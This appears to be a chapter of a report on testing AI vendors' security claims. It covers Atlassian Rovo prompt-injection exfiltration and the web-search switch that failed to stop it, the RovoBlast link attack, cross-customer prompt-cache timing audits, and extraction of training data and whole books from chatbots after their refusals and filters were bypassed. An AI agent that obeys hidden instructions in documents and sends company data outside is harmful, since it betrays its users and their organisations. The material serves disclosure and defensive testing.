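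*DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a new DLP rule that can also stop Copilot from using e-mail from outside the company in its answers. The rule resembles the defence Reddy and Gujral suggested against EchoLeak, except that the customer has to turn it on. Each such change can turn a documented exception into a failure, so testers should keep a dated copy of the documentation with their results.

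### Rovo's web search switch

Atlassian makes Jira, where companies track tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both, along with connected products from other companies. Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation. Atlassian told customers in *Bring the power of the Web to your Rovo Agents*, a post from around February 2026, that with web search off, "Agents will stay strictly internal".

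"Strictly" makes this an absolute claim, so one request from an agent to an outside server would refute it. The post made this promise for agents that customers configure themselves, but not for Rovo's ordinary chat. However, Atlassian Community's training page *Administer Rovo* says that a single decision will "consistently affect" Rovo's search, chat and agents. A customer who had read both would reasonably expect the chat to stay internal too.

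*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test of Rovo by PromptArmor, an AI security company. A user uploaded a document containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, then sent what it found to PromptArmor's server in a web request. It didn't ask for approval, and a user who reopened the chat later saw only the suggested ticket changes.

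The attack also worked with web search switched off. The switch stopped Rovo from searching the web but didn't remove a separate tool for opening web addresses. That tool would open addresses Rovo had put together itself, including ones that contained company data.

An administrator could easily have missed this. To check a web search switch, they would naturally turn it off and ask for something found only on the web, such as this morning's news. Rovo would probably have failed to find it, and the administrator would have concluded that the switch worked, which would have been correct for searching. But someone who turns off web search to prevent leaks needs to know whether data can still get out, and they could have learned that only by checking whether any reached an outside server.

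The Hacker News (2026) notes that only PromptArmor has reported the bypass. It also questions PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click", since the victim has to give Rovo the malicious content and make a request. Rovo could send out only data that the victim was allowed to see, so the attack didn't bypass Atlassian's access permissions. PromptArmor mentions images in Rovo's answers as another possible way to send data out, but it didn't demonstrate a complete attack using them.

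### Atlassian's response and the second switch

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing further, and published on 5 August, 74 days after its report. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August.

Atlassian did give a statement to the press that month, for an article about a different flaw. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* quotes a spokesperson saying that an attack requires a user to give Rovo untrusted content. The spokesperson compared this to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. This advice would help against a suspicious download, but PromptArmor also lists support tickets, which outsiders often write, as a possible source of injected instructions. The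 statement also does not explain what the web search switch was supposed to prevent.

Atlassian's current documentation, *Manage web access for Rovo*, describes two switches. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for them. PromptArmor had found that turning off web search removed only the ability to search. In August, The Hacker News wrote that Atlassian's page didn't specify whether the search setting also covered addresses that Rovo composed and opened itself, so Atlassian probably clarified this later. The page doesn't mention PromptArmor, and Atlassian may have planned the change anyway.

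Because web search and web access have separate switches, a customer who turns off only web search should expect Rovo to keep opening web pages. PromptArmor's result would then be documented behaviour, and the claim to test is that turning off web access prevents it. A good test would repeat the request with web access on and off, using invented tickets and the tester's own server. If the data reaches the server only when web access is on, the new web access switch blocks this route. Atlassian warns that a connected tool may still work with web access off, so each connection needs its own test.

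This may be a better outcome than at AWS, which corrected its description of AgentCore's sandbox mode but did not fix the leak. Atlassian's customers have a new control, though it only helps those who know about it. Rovo can open public pages by default, so an administrator who turned off web search in the spring and hasn't revisited the settings since should check the new control.

### RovoBlast

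The flaw described in the SecurityWeek article was RovoBlast, which Varonis published on 7 August, two days after PromptArmor's report. It is easy to confuse with the flaw PromptArmor reported, since both let an attacker use Rovo to send out data that the victim could see. In Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), the attacker put instructions in a link to Rovo, and one click loaded them into the victim's chat. The data then left through Rovo's built-in research agent. The attack is closely related to Reprompt, the link attack that Varonis had found in Copilot Personal.

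Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on its servers on 8 July, and the person who reported it confirmed the fix. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later, which suggests that the fix didn't cover the file attack. RovoBlast also wasn't presented as a test of the web search switch, so it can't confirm PromptArmor's finding about that setting.

### Settings that do less than their names suggest

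Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that customers worried by either flaw can't remove Rovo completely, though administrators can block it for particular apps. The Hacker News found in Atlassian's documentation that blocking Rovo for one Jira-family app leaves Rovo's search and chat available as long as another Jira-family app on the same site still has Rovo enabled. Administrators therefore can't tell from the list of blocked apps alone whether Rovo is still available.

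Other vendors describe their web search switches in similar terms. According to AWS's *Admin controls*, its Quick Research assistant will "only use internal data sources" when web search is off, which keeps research within the organisation's "controlled data environment". The first phrase describes where the assistant gets its information, while the second implies that the information stays inside the organisation. PromptArmor's result with Rovo is not evidence that Quick Research leaks data, but it is a good reason to test the two claims separately.

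## Claims that customers' data is kept apart: the timing audit of 17 model providers

Customers can test a label or a web search switch by turning it on and off. Checking whether a vendor keeps their data apart from other customers' data is harder, because that depends on machines only the vendor controls. Model providers process many customers' prompts on the same hardware, usually with a prompt cache. The cache can leak information between customers, as the package service behind ChatGPT's sandboxes did.

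When OpenAI announced its prompt cache in October 2024, it made an absolute claim: "Prompt caches are not shared between organizations."

### How a cache can reveal someone else's prompt

A model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing the text that follows. In the models behind chatbots, these numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 3,000 tokens have the same keys and values for that part. A prompt cache saves these numbers when the model processes the first prompt and loads them for the second, so the model doesn't have to calculate them again.

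Prompt caching saves the provider computing power, and OpenAI currently discounts reused input by up to 95%. It also makes responses start sooner, because the model would otherwise have to process the whole prompt before writing its first word. The prompts must match exactly from the beginning, so one changed word near the start prevents almost all reuse. Prompts below a minimum length aren't cached. The minimum is 1,024 tokens for OpenAI's recent models and between 512 and 4,096 for Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

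The leak comes from how soon an answer starts. The cache doesn't insert one customer's text into another's answer, since the model writes a new answer each time. Suppose a company sends a provider a long confidential report to summarise, and a rival who has obtained a copy sends the same report a few minutes later. If the two companies share a cache, the rival's answer will probably start sooner than usual for a document of that length, which is evidence that another customer recently submitted the report. Security researchers call this a timing side channel.

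How much anyone can learn this way depends on who shares the cache:

| Level of sharing | Whose earlier prompts can speed up a request | What a fast response can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Per user | The user's own | Nothing about anyone else |
| Per organisation | Those of anyone in the same customer organisation | That a colleague sent a prompt with the same beginning, perhaps from a document the user isn't allowed to open |
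| Global | Those of any customer | That a stranger did |

### The design of the audit

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford University tested which of these levels applied at 17 providers. They controlled both the "victim" and "attacker" accounts and used random text as prompts, so they didn't need to probe for any real customer's data.

They measured response times under two conditions. In the first, the attacker's account sent a new prompt, which no cache could contain. In the second, the victim's account sent a prompt, and the attacker's account then sent one with the same beginning. They collected 250 response times for each condition, mixing the two conditions in random order. Otherwise, a server that became busier during the afternoon could have made one condition look slower.

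The null hypothesis was that both sets of times came from the same distribution. This would be true if the provider had no cache, or if the attacker's account couldn't use the victim's entries, because the provider would then process every prompt from scratch. The researchers could test each level of sharing by changing who owned the two accounts. A cache is per-user if one user's prompts speed up only that user's later requests, and global if they also speed up requests from an unrelated organisation.

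To compare the two sets of times, Gu and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let H(t) be the share of possible cache hits that received a response within t seconds, and M(t) the same share for the new prompts. The test finds the time at which H is furthest ahead of M:

D = max over t of [H(t) − M(t)]

If 80% of the possible hits but only 45% of the new prompts have received a response within 0.4 seconds, and the gap is never wider, D is 0.35. The test is one-sided because the researchers were looking only for faster responses, which a cache should produce. It compares whole distributions, which is useful for internet timings because a few very slow responses can distort an average.

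The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. With n samples in each condition, it is approximately:

p ≈ exp(−nD²)

For n = 250 and D = 0.35, p is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### Why the threshold was 10⁻⁸

Many scientific studies treat p < 0.05 as significant. With 250 samples per condition, a gap of about 11 percentage points would meet that threshold. Gu and colleagues required p < 10⁻⁸, which takes a gap of about 27 points, and they also corrected for the number of tests.

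The researchers were testing many companies, and a false positive would mean publicly and wrongly accusing a named company of sharing a cache between customers. If none of 17 providers had a cache and each received one test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 1 − 0.95^17, or 58%. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, even 100 tests would have at most a one in a million chance of producing one. Such a strict threshold is practical here because a tester who needs more evidence can send more requests.

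The threshold protects only against differences that arise by chance. If the two conditions differed in some way besides the cache, more samples would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The threshold also makes it easier to miss real leaks that change the response time only slightly.

### The results from 2024

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers and detected caching at 8 and global cache sharing at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the providers where they detected no caching. This is a conflict of interest, but anyone with two accounts could have repeated the measurements.

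OpenAI's results differed between products. Gu and colleagues found global cache sharing for an embedding model, the kind used in search. They detected no sharing between organisations for a chat model, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim, so a tester who checked only the chat model would have missed the sharing. OpenAI made the claim in an announcement about caching for its chat models, and could say that it never covered embeddings. But a customer who read that prompt caches "are not shared" would hardly have expected an exception for the model that processed their document archive.

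Gu and colleagues also inferred from the embedding result that OpenAI's model was a decoder-only Transformer, a design that reads text from left to right. OpenAI hadn't published this. The model reused its processing of the beginning of a prompt when the ending changed, which works only if that processing doesn't depend on what comes later. Some embedding models read text in both directions, so a new ending changes the calculation for every token.

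The researchers told the providers about the caching before publishing in February 2025, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. The list of seven providers therefore describes the services in autumn 2024 and can't be used to choose a provider today.

### The DeepSeek result

DeepSeek (2024) announced in August 2024 that it cached prompts on disk, and that each user's cache was "isolated and logically invisible to others". A month or two later, Gu and colleagues ran a timing test on DeepSeek and found no evidence of caching (p = 0.75). But the counts of cached input tokens in DeepSeek's responses confirmed that the cache was working, so the timing test had missed it.

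Several things could explain this. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) shows that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared beginning, model size, system load and hardware. Ordinary variations in network and server speed can also hide a small time saving.

The result for DeepSeek is uninformative about its isolation claim because the test failed its control. It didn't detect an account reusing its own prompt. The same doubt applies to the other eight providers where the audit detected nothing, unless separate evidence shows they had no cache. Unlike a long run of clean canary trials, which limits how high the leak rate can be, a negative timing result doesn't limit how often customers share a cache. They could share it every time with too little effect on speed for the test to detect.

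### Later audits and the OpenRouter problem

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) extended the audit with tests in November and December 2025. It used the same threshold and 250 pairs of measurements per scenario, but also read the cached-token counts that some providers report. It tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, first directly and then through the intermediary OpenRouter. OpenRouter signs in to each provider with its own credentials by default, but customers can supply theirs.

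The table shows what happened when the two requests came from different accounts. The p-values are for the timing test.

| Provider | Used directly | Through OpenRouter, with its credentials | Through OpenRouter, with customers' own credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | No sharing detected (p = 0.61) | Sharing detected from timing (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected (p = 0.61) |
| Groq | No sharing detected (p = 0.008) | Sharing detected from reported counts (p = 0.002) | No sharing detected (p = 0.69) |
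| OpenAI | No sharing detected (p = 0.69) | Reported counts showed reuse in 4.8% of requests (p = 0.61) | No sharing detected (p = 0.16) |

Fireworks is the most useful provider to compare with 2024, when Gu and colleagues found that it shared its cache among all customers. Fahey's timing test detected caching within one Fireworks account, which showed that the test worked there, but detected none between two accounts. This suggests that Fireworks had separated its customers' caches by late 2025, at least for the model he tested. His OpenAI test used a chat model, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the embedding model.

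Groq's results illustrate the trade-off in choosing a threshold. With the usual 5% threshold, Fahey would have accused Groq of sharing caches between its direct customers, although the reported counts showed no sign of it. With the 10⁻⁸ threshold, his timing test missed the cache sharing through OpenRouter that the counts clearly showed. The timing test also missed OpenAI's caching within a single account, much as the earlier audit had missed DeepSeek's.

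The 4.8% figure for OpenAI falls below Fahey's standard for a detection from counts, which was reuse in more than half of requests. But it is still hard to dismiss, because the prompts were long and random, and a second account had no obvious way to match one unless it was using the first account's cache.

Fahey concludes that OpenRouter's shared credentials cause the problem. Providers see all the customers behind one set of credentials as a single organisation. OpenAI's claim about organisations is still literally true, but it doesn't protect OpenRouter's customers from each other. Fahey contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but didn't respond after he sent an invitation.

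The sharing was still happening the following summer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined OpenRouter and similar services using reported counts of cache reuse instead of response times. One of their accounts sent a long random prompt, and a second account sent the same text. The first account then repeated the prompt to confirm it was still cached, and the second account sent an unrelated prompt to check that the provider didn't report reuse for everything.

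The researchers selected 28 model names on OpenRouter by popularity, before knowing any results. Twelve showed sharing between accounts on at least one route, one did not, and 11 gave inconclusive results. The researchers did not test the other four. The 12 accounted for about a third of the text processed by the eligible models, but this doesn't mean that a third of the traffic was exposed, because OpenRouter can send requests for the same model along different routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

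They also ran five open-source programs that companies use to build such services. By default, none gave each customer separate credentials for the model provider. When two customers shared credentials, one could detect the other's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic through all five programs.

Separate credentials help only if the provider also gives them separate caches, and providers limit how many separate caches a company can have. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a company has to ask OpenAI to create another organisation. Anthropic allows up to 100 workspaces per organisation. An intermediary with more customers than separate caches has to make some customers share a cache unless it adds its own way to separate them.

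### Detecting a prompt and recovering one

All these audits tested whether an account could recognise a prompt that the tester already had. This can be a serious leak, because a competitor could confirm that a supposedly leaked set of instructions is genuine, or that someone is processing a particular document. However, a match doesn't identify the customer, and the test works only until the cache entry expires.

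Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. An attacker would have to start from a known beginning, guess what comes next and use the cache to check each guess. The correct continuation has to be among the guesses. Each guess also enters the cache, so a wrong one may look right if it is tried again, and requests may reach different machines.

Gu and colleagues showed that caches were shared and that this might make it possible to extract prompts, but they tried to extract prompts and failed. Fahey overstates their result by writing that they had demonstrated the attack's feasibility across major providers.

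On one commercial service, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words from a prompt that they had planted through another of their own accounts. Each word was one of four known options, which made 65,536 sequences possible. The experiment took 258 requests, including the controls. When they repeated the control without the planted prompt, the signal disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from that prompt's cache entry.

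Picking the right word from four known options is far easier than reading a stranger's e-mail. Two attempts with eight options per word did not achieve a full recovery because some responses didn't come from the expected cache. The researchers estimate that the same method would take 98,370 requests with 2,048 options per word. They found no stable commercial setting in which they could extract arbitrary text.

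Laboratory attacks are more successful, partly because researchers control the conditions. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) simulates a response time of 5 milliseconds for a cached prompt and 50 for a new one. In Fahey's test of Fireworks through OpenRouter, the averages were 386 and 428 milliseconds. *CacheSolidarity* reports that a language model correctly guessed hidden information in up to 52.5% of prompts containing secrets. Many secrets are therefore easy to guess from the surrounding text, but an attacker on a commercial service would still have to find out which guesses were right.

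### Current claims and untested boundaries

Providers now describe the boundaries of their caches in more detail, although they don't all use the same ones.

| Provider | Who can share a cache, according to the provider |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organisation and processing region |
| Anthropic | Users in the same organisation, and on some platforms only those in the same workspace |
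| Google Cloud, for Anthropic's models | Users in the same Google Cloud project |
| DeepSeek | Only the same user, according to the 2024 announcement |

Anthropic says that on Google Cloud it separates caches only by organisation, while Google Cloud says that each cache is "unique to your Google Cloud project". The difference matters to a company that uses separate projects to keep departments apart. A tester could check which claim is correct by using two projects in one organisation, after first confirming that the cache works within one project.

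DeepSeek's current technical guide, *Context Caching*, describes how the cache works but doesn't repeat the promise of isolation. This omission doesn't mean DeepSeek has withdrawn the promise. According to the guide, unused entries can remain for a few hours to a few days, which would give an attacker more time than a cache that expires within minutes.

Other results from 2024 are out of date because the services have changed. Gu and colleagues detected no caching at Mistral, but Mistral AI's *Prompt caching* now explains how to use caching. OpenAI said in 2024 that it always removed cache entries within an hour of their last use, but its current limit is 24 hours.

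OpenAI has also acknowledged the risk within a single organisation. If a company builds a support chatbot on its account, OpenAI treats all the chatbot's users as part of one organisation. OpenAI warns developers about "cache-hit probing", in which one user submits possible prompts to find out whether another has already sent them. It recommends giving each user a separate cache key, a label that the developer attaches to requests.

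It isn't clear how completely these keys separate users. OpenAI's main guide says that a key "separates cache reuse between groups of requests", but also describes the purpose as separate accounting. Its troubleshooting guide says that after a key changes, OpenAI can report a miss "without a physical cache miss". A user could therefore see a count of zero even when the provider had reused saved work. Checking the counts can confirm that the accounting is separate, but finding differences in speed would also require a timing test.

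Many customers send the same long instructions, especially for coding agents, so sharing a cache between them saves processing. *Mirage* (2026) notes that giving each user a separate cache prevents leaks between customers but loses these savings. Delaying fast responses to match slow ones would hide the timing differences but also remove the speed advantage of caching.

Sun and colleagues propose sharing only instructions that are already public and separating everything from the first private word onwards. In a simulation based on 3,000 real conversations, this raised costs by 1.7 to 2.5%, whereas full separation made them two to three times as high. The main part of this defence is a label derived from each customer's identity. They tested it with one program connected to OpenAI, and the label stopped the sharing in all three trials. But OpenAI documents the setting they used as a way to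 route requests, not as a security boundary, so the defence could stop working if OpenAI changed how it handles requests.

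## Claims that models do not reveal training data: extraction tests on commercial chatbots

Training data can stay in a model for as long as the model is in use, whereas a prompt cache keeps a customer's text for hours or days. During training, a company adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting the training text. Researchers say that a model has memorised a passage if it predicts the passage well enough to reproduce it. They call it extraction when someone gets the model to output the passage.

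### Three claims about memorisation

In 2023 the US Copyright Office asked AI companies how they use other people's work. According to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), OpenAI answered that models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google answered that there is "no copy of the training data" in the model itself. Both are claims about what the model contains, as is a similar statement from Meta that The Decoder reports.

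In response to a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, OpenAI (2024) also called memorisation "a rare failure of the learning process" and said it had measures to "prevent regurgitation in model outputs", meaning the repetition of training text. A year later, it told the US government that its models are "trained not to replicate works for consumption by the public", as MacRumors' *OpenAI Calls on U.S. Government to Let It Freely Use Copyrighted Material* (2025) reports.

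| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The model holds no copies | It produces a long passage that it could only have learned in training |
| The model rarely repeats training text | Ordinary use produces copied passages more often than "rare" allows |
| The product blocks such output | A copied passage reaches the user |

A model might contain a whole novel that a filter never lets through, so the claim that it doesn't reveal training data can be true even if the claim that it doesn't store any is false. OpenAI's post says "rare" without giving a number, so that claim can't be tested. OpenAI also tells users that its models "don't store data like a database", which is nearly impossible to refute because a model could recite an entire novel without working like a database.

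### How testers recognise memorised text

The usual test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model that gives the correct next token a 90% chance at every step will produce a particular 50-token passage only 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 50% per token, the chance is about one in 10^15. A model that reproduces 50 tokens of unusual prose therefore gave almost all of them a probability close to 1, and memorisation is usually the only plausible reason.

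Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia entries. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for about 7.5% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text.

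A prompt can also supply the text that a test is meant to extract. If a tester includes a famous speech in the prompt and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will do so, but it would repeat a paragraph the tester wrote that morning equally well. In a less obvious case, an automated search found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues used the same procedure to obtain a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made years after the model was trained. The procedure therefore can't show that the model memorised the Gretzky quotation, though it may well have.

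Their solution is a control condition. They score a suspected passage by how readily the model generates it, then score N similar passages that it can't have seen:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the suspected passage, the p-value is 0.001. The result depends on the controls, which should match the suspected passage in source, format and length. A high p-value doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the passage, because the model might reproduce it in response to a different prompt.

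The same method shows why the first claim in the table can be false while the other two are true. For some books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, a 50-token passage with a probability as low as 10^-27 was still more likely than any passage in a comparable book the model had not seen. The model had learned something about that particular passage, but nobody could generate enough text with it to see the passage appear.

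### The problem of a closed training set

Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a given passage. They also often receive only the model's text and not its probabilities. They have to find the output elsewhere, such as on the web, and infer from a long exact match that the company trained on that passage. A chatbot with web search might have looked the passage up, so the tester needs to turn search off.

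This approach misses memorised text that the tester can't find anywhere. It can also miss close copies. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, notes that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work that nobody can extract word for word. A tester who accepts small differences has to require longer matches, or coincidences will count as copies.

### The 2023 test of ChatGPT

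Because the training set was closed, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) built a substitute in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They combined four public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte dataset and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after looking for accidental overlaps between a large public dataset and news articles written after it. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

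Researchers first gave ChatGPT, then running on gpt-3.5-turbo, several thousand prompts asking it to continue snippets of text. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced were part of copied passages. If each passage was 50 tokens long, that is about one copied passage per 250,000 tokens.

The researchers then found a kind of prompt that made the model drop its conversational style and produce text resembling its training data. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, including poems, code, paragraphs from novels and people's contact details. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. The count is probably too low. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 online, but only 70 had matched the dataset they used to check outputs.

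The researchers discovered the attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published after waiting 90 days. They thanked OpenAI for its help in mitigating the flaw. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, but their evidence was exact matches between the model's output and public text, which leaves little room for bias. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, and the result doesn't show how a current version of ChatGPT would respond.

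### Why ordinary use had looked safe

After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. OpenAI had further trained ChatGPT to answer users' messages and decline some requests, so it rarely continued a passage even if it could. Anyone using it normally would have seen almost no text copied from its training data.

Nasr and colleagues ran the standard test for memorisation on the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, giving it all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had produced every one of those endings before, so the test alone would have missed over 90% of the passages that ChatGPT had certainly memorised. A related OpenAI model that wasn't built for conversation completed 75%.

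OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is rare is compatible with the 0.02% figure, at least for ordinary use. The claim that models store no copies is much harder to defend, because the further training changed how often ChatGPT recited passages but did not remove them from the model.

Other measurements of ordinary use give much higher figures. heise online's *Autocomplete* cites a 2024 study from ETH Zurich in which up to 15% of the output of commercial models matched text on the internet. That figure is comparable with 0.02% only if both studies required matches of the same length, because many short phrases appear on thousands of web pages.

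### Whole books from commercial models

By 2025, researchers had extracted nearly entire books from open models, but commercial products had more safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial products between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more. They supplied none of the text after the opening, so the model could not have copied it from their prompts.

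The output often differed from the book in small ways. The researchers joined matching stretches separated by only a few words, then discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. Their main measure is the share of the book that remains:

recall = matched words in passages of at least 100 words / words in the whole book

The results below are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

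| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass the models' safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, though in early trials a filter against reciting copyrighted text had cut off Gemini's answers. The researchers changed their requests and settings until the filter no longer cut them off.

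The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of the models could continue even its opening. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce matches by itself, though one book is a small control.

The Harry Potter results are not typical. The researchers tested 13 older books, most of them chosen because an open model had memorised them, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. But Claude produced over 94% of four books, two of which, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, are still under US copyright. One book, *The Duchess War*, failed the first step with every model.

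The figures are also not a ranking of the vendors, because the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model and usually reported the best run. GPT-4.1's 4.0% comes from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. The researchers recovered more text from it when they started again at each chapter and repeated refused requests. The low figure therefore reflects OpenAI's safeguards more than how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorised.

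Those safeguards limited how much text could be extracted. GPT-4.1 produced one chapter of the novel after thousands of attempts to bypass its refusals, while Grok reproduced most of a copyrighted novel on request. The third claim, that the product blocks such output, was therefore partly true for OpenAI and clearly false for Grok.

### Extraction after fine-tuning

Vendors also let customers fine-tune some models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning weakens the protection in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which refused direct requests for long copyrighted excerpts. After being fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full text, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that weren't among the fine-tuning examples.

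The models must have contained the text of the books before they were fine-tuned. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuning on examples from a single novelist, Haruki Murakami, led the models to reproduce passages by more than 30 unrelated authors, while fine-tuning on synthetic text led them to reproduce almost nothing. A vendor that relies on refusals and filters therefore has to test them again for every way that customers can modify the model.

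All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and vendors have since released newer ones. The percentages can't be applied to today's chatbots, which may have memorised more training data but may also have better filters.

### Vendors' replies and court rulings

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four vendors on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, but this may have been unrelated to the report, since vendors regularly retire old models. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems. The Atlantic asked the companies for interviews about memorisation, and all declined.

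OpenAI replied to the New York Times that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles, and had either told the model to regurgitate or picked the best of many attempts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that OpenAI called the outputs "highly anomalous" in court. OpenAI also argued that the articles were old and had spread to many other websites.

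If the Times needed many attempts, its examples are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see, so OpenAI's answer is reasonable where the claim is about normal use. It is a poor answer to the claim about stored copies, because an excerpt in the prompt doesn't contain the paragraphs that come after it. OpenAI also pointed out that its terms forbid such manipulation, but those terms won't stop someone who wants the data.

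Courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the parties presented different evidence. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music-licensing organisation showed that ChatGPT could closely reproduce song lyrics. The court ruled that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. According to The Atlantic, the judge compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which stores a song or picture in compressed form. OpenAI has appealed.

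In June 2025, US judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. Neither group of plaintiffs had presented strong evidence that the models could output their books. The Atlantic reports that the *Kadrey* judge relied on expert testimony that Meta's model could reproduce no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The *Bartz* judge acknowledged that Claude had memorised large parts of books, but the plaintiffs hadn't complained about that. The rulings therefore can't support a general claim that models contain no copies.

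Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, told The Atlantic that he wasn't sure whether a model "contains" a book or has instructions for making a copy on request. The distinction may matter in court, but it makes little difference to someone worried about a leak, because the model can output the text in either case.

### From famous books to private records

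A chatbot that can recite *Harry Potter* may not be able to recite a customer's medical file, because copies of and quotations from a famous novel appear all over the web, while a medical file may occur in the training data once or not at all. Nasr and colleagues found that text with many duplicates was easier to extract, and OpenAI says that repetition makes memorisation more common. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Lemley, Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models they tested hadn't memorised most books, although Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely.

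The 2023 test is better evidence about personal data. Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs that their attack obtained from ChatGPT and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them. One contained an e-mail signature with someone's contact details. When an output seemed to contain personal information, the information was real 85.8% of the time, so an attacker would have had good reason to believe it. The researchers identified dozens of people, but the 16.9% is a share of outputs and does not measure the share of people whose data the model could reveal.

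The researchers confirmed all of that information by finding it in public datasets, so their method couldn't have recognised a record from a private conversation, even if ChatGPT had printed it in full. Such conversations can enter the training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users among its sources. On its consumer privacy page, OpenAI says that it tries to remove personal identifiers from training data "wherever possible" and trains its models to decline requests for private information. Removing identifiers could prevent memorisation, but training models to decline requests is the kind of protection that made ChatGPT look safe in 2023 before the researchers extracted its training data.

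In a more direct test, the tester would enter invented records, called canaries, through an account that allows training. They would enter some once and others many times, and hold back similar records as controls. If a later model reproduced the entered records but none of the controls, that would be strong evidence of a leak. If it reproduced nothing, the tester wouldn't know whether the vendor had filtered the records out, had never used the conversations, or had trained a model that needed a different prompt. The vendor could answer most of these questions, since it can plant canaries directly in the training data and measure the probabilities the trained model assigns to them.

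## Privacy policies checked against network traffic: custom GPTs and browser assistants

A company can keep its customers' conversations out of its training data and still pass them to an advertising network. Testers can often detect this without attacking anything. They sign up under an invented name, use the product as a customer would, record what it sends and to whom, and compare those records with the privacy policy.

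Browsers encrypt what they send, so the tester runs a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the internet, and sets the browser to trust it. The proxy can then decrypt each request and save a copy. The tester searches the copies for the invented details (canary data).

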